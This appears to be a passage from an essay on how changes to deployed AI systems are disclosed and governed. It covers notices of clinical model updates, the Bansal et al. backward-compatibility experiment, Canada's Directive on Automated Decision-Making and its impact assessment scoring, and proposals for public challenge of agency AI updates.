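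Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single set of measures or thresholds suits every system, and they want providers to document the reasons for their choices. They also allow a provider to give declines more weight than improvements. A provider that decides an update is too small to announce is responsible for that decision, which others can review later. A provider may still prefer to send few notices, so the doctors who use the system should help choose the measures.

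Even well-chosen averages can hide a change in who gets which recommendation. Suppose the old version recommends transfer for 300 of 1,000 elderly patients, and the new version also recommends it for 300 but replaces 100 of the original patients with 100 others. The advice has then changed for 200 patients, although the average is the same. Counting the changed recommendations, as with the shop tool's shortlist, would reveal this. Such a count is also closer than an average to the definition of update opacity.

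Another weakness of the rule is that it always compares the system with the version that first went into service. Suppose a second update returns all three measurements to their original values. The distance is then zero and users get no notice, although they have just got used to more transfers. If the second update instead changes nothing, the distance is still 0.14 and they get another notice. It would be better to compare the system with the version described in users' last notice. Small changes would still add up, because the reference version would change only when users were told of a change. The originally approved version should remain the reference for deciding when the system needs a new assessment.

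### When a more accurate model harms its user

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested how people cope with updates to an AI system. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin advised them whether each of 150 objects was defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but paid nothing.

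Marvin's advice was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted it would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Workers earned more when the update removed some old errors and added no new ones. When it introduced new errors, they did worse than workers who kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn again where Marvin went wrong.

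The payments show how costly this can be. A worker who knows all of Marvin's original weaknesses earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the updated Marvin errs on 15 per cent of objects, none of them the kind it used to get wrong, and the worker keeps following her old rule. She then earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. If she knew about the new errors, she would earn 3.4 cents. The update can therefore raise her earnings by at most 0.2 cents per object, but it lowers them by 3 cents if she doesn't know about the new errors.

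The experiment compared types of update, not types of notice, so it shows a harm that notices might prevent but not whether they do. Ferrario and Hatherley also leave testing different notices to future work. The workers found out after every object whether they had chosen well, but a doctor may never learn that a transfer was unnecessary and so could take much longer to adjust.

Providers can also make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. An ordinary update would probably be less disruptive, because it rarely starts from a model trained on so few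 examples.

To improve compatibility, the researchers added a penalty to training:

total loss = L + λ · D

L is the usual measure of error, D is the new model's error on examples the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Moderate values of λ made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but very high compatibility brought a larger loss. Unlike a penalty on every departure from the old version, this one doesn't penalize corrections of the old version's mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users, although the benefit varied greatly between them.

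### What a useful notice contains

Announcing every update would overwhelm users. A doctor who uses eight systems that each change monthly would get 96 notices a year, and would probably learn to dismiss them unread. A single product updated as often as Cursor's Composer could produce almost five notices a day.

Ferrario and Hatherley suggest putting a short banner in the software that doctors already use. Their example gives the date of the update and adds, "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." A doctor could tap the banner to see which recommendations had changed, for which patients and in which direction. Hospital managers would get a longer summary, and auditors a full record with the test results and the reason for the update.

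The banner is short enough to read in an emergency, but the doctor can't tell from it whether to trust a transfer recommendation more or less than before. In the invented figures, 250 of every 1,000 patients over 75 need a transfer. The old version recommended 300 transfers, of which 220 (73 per cent) were right. The new version recommends 410, of which 215 (52 per cent) are right. A better banner would read: "More transfer recommendations for over-75s. About half are right, down from three-quarters."

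A hospital that saw those figures before release might well refuse the update. It should get them early enough to do so, because warning doctors that a model has got worse for elderly patients is a poor substitute for fixing it.

Ferrario and Hatherley also want a record that the hospital or its staff acknowledged each notice. This would fix the problem in their scenario, where nobody could show what the junior doctor knew. But it could also shift blame unfairly onto her, because tapping a banner at three in the morning is good evidence that she saw it and only weak evidence that she understood how to change her decisions.

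### How Canada assesses automated decisions

The stroke system's use stayed the same while its advice changed. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers the reverse, where a government department puts the same system to a new use. The directive applies to software that makes or supports decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as decisions about benefits, entry to Canada and jobs in the public service.

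The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to improve transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

Before using a system, a department must complete an impact assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels:

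- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 per cent or more

If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, it can deduct 15 per cent from the system's risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent and falls in Level III. With 62 points for safeguards, its risk score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a person had to make the final decision at Level III, but software could decide alone at Level II.

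One question is whether the algorithm will learn and change as people use it. The section on the algorithm is worth only 15 of the 169 points, so switching from a locked model to online learning could raise the total score through that section by at most 9 percentage points. Under the instructions, departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer, which on a question about risk makes a system look safer than it may be. A department that doesn't know whether its supplier's model keeps learning should have to find out or give the higher-risk answer.

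Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and they publish the final version online. They must then review, approve and update it on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope of use change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems, and for those that affect many people or operate in fast-changing conditions.

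### Which changes require a revised assessment

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of changes that do and don't count as significant. These examples are for systems that predate April 2020, which come under the directive once a department significantly modifies them. When a department significantly modifies a newer system, it must complete an updated assessment.

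| Counts as a significant modification | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Improving the system's analytical capabilities | Routine maintenance and security patches |
| Applying it to a different group of people | Moving it unchanged to another host |
| Using it for a related or different service | Retraining that doesn't significantly affect its capabilities or functioning |

The left-hand column covers scope drift better than the EU AI Act's test for substantial modification, which, read literally, requires a change to the system itself. At the invented supermarket chain, a regional manager used an unchanged recruitment tool to decide whom to dismiss. If a Canadian department did the same, using the system for a different service would require a new assessment. The directive protects federal employees as well as the public, and the guide specifically includes tools that screen CVs.

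The guide is less clear about retraining, because it doesn't define "significantly". A department could decide that an update like the stroke system's was routine because overall accuracy had barely changed. It could avoid this by setting limits in its first assessment, including one for each group of people the system affects.

The directive also has large gaps in coverage. It applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to the Canada Revenue Agency. It excludes national security systems too, though the government encourages their operators to comply where they can. It does cover trials whose results affect real people, so a department can't avoid an assessment by calling a new use a pilot.

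### What the people affected find out

The 2023 text required no advance notice at Level I. At Level II and above, departments had to tell people in plain language, through every service channel in use, that an automated system would make or help make the decision. At Levels III and IV, they also had to publish a description of the system. Anyone denied a benefit or service by a system above Level I was entitled to an explanation. Departments also had to tell people about any available ways to challenge a decision. The Secretariat's 2026 instructions still list such recourse as a requirement at every level.

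The notice in the 2023 text covers the use of automation but not changes to it. Someone who applied for a benefit in 2024 and again in 2026 could get the same notice both times, even if the department had replaced the model in between. To learn about the change, the applicant would have to find the revised assessment and compare it with the old one.

That depends on departments publishing their assessments. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be available on the government's open data portal, "and some are", which implies that others are missing.

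A public register that the Government of Canada announced in November 2025 makes it easier to see which federal AI systems exist (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, studied all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86 per cent were for internal use. The entries describe the technology but give little information about how staff use their own judgement, what training they get or how they deal with uncertainty. The researchers call this "visibility without contestability", because people can find out that a system exists without learning enough to challenge it. The register also doesn't provide a compliance rate for the directive, since many of the listed systems don't make or support decisions about people.

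Even when an assessment is public, it can be hard to tell whether anyone has revised it. Veterans Affairs Canada's assessment of its Mental Health Benefit appeared on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* in December 2022, and its record was modified in November 2024. The portal's search listing doesn't show what changed, so this could be a new assessment or a correction to the web page. Routine work on the portal is a plausible explanation, because the listing for the questionnaire has a modification date one day later. Keeping every version of an assessment, with a short list of changes, would fix this with little effort.

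### Who can object to a change

The value of a notice depends on what its recipient can do about the change.

| Who gets the notice | What they find out, and when | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other frontline users | How the advice has changed, when they next use the system, under Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal | Rely on the advice less, or overrule it |
| Hospitals and other deployers | A fuller summary, which should come before release | Delay or refuse the update, if their contract allows it |
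| Bank supervisors | The planned change, at least two months ahead for the middle grade | Decide that it needs approval |
| People subject to Canadian government decisions | That a system is involved, before the decision; changes to it, from a published assessment | Challenge the decision, but not the update |
| ChatGPT users | Even subtle updates, if OpenAI keeps its 2025 promise | Complain, or stop using the product |

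Deployers are usually in the best position to object to an update, since they can test it on their own cases before it affects anyone. Stroke patients can't act on a notice in an emergency, so they depend on the hospital having tested the update.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a stronger role for the American public when a government agency changes its AI. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo argues that some updates effectively amend the rule a system applies, and that an agency making such an update should have to follow a new legal process. For example, if an update to a model for disability claims meant that claimants needed stronger medical evidence, the agency would have changed who gets a benefit, even if it called the update maintenance.

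US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. Applying this process to AI systems would let people object before an update affected them, but it would be far too slow for most updates. Caputo describes an air pollution rule that took three years to change one number and drew 700,000 comments. The requirement to consult would therefore have to exclude ordinary retraining, and an agency would need a way to repair a dangerous model immediately and consult the public afterwards.

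For most updates, it would be more practical to give people better ways to challenge individual decisions. The 2023 text of Canada's directive already required departments that use proprietary software to keep every released version of it. If someone appealed against a refusal made soon after an update, the department could run the application through the old and new versions and disclose any difference. If the results differed, the applicant would know that the update had affected her case and could ask an official to justify the change. The difference wouldn't prove that the refusal was wrong, because the new version might be better.
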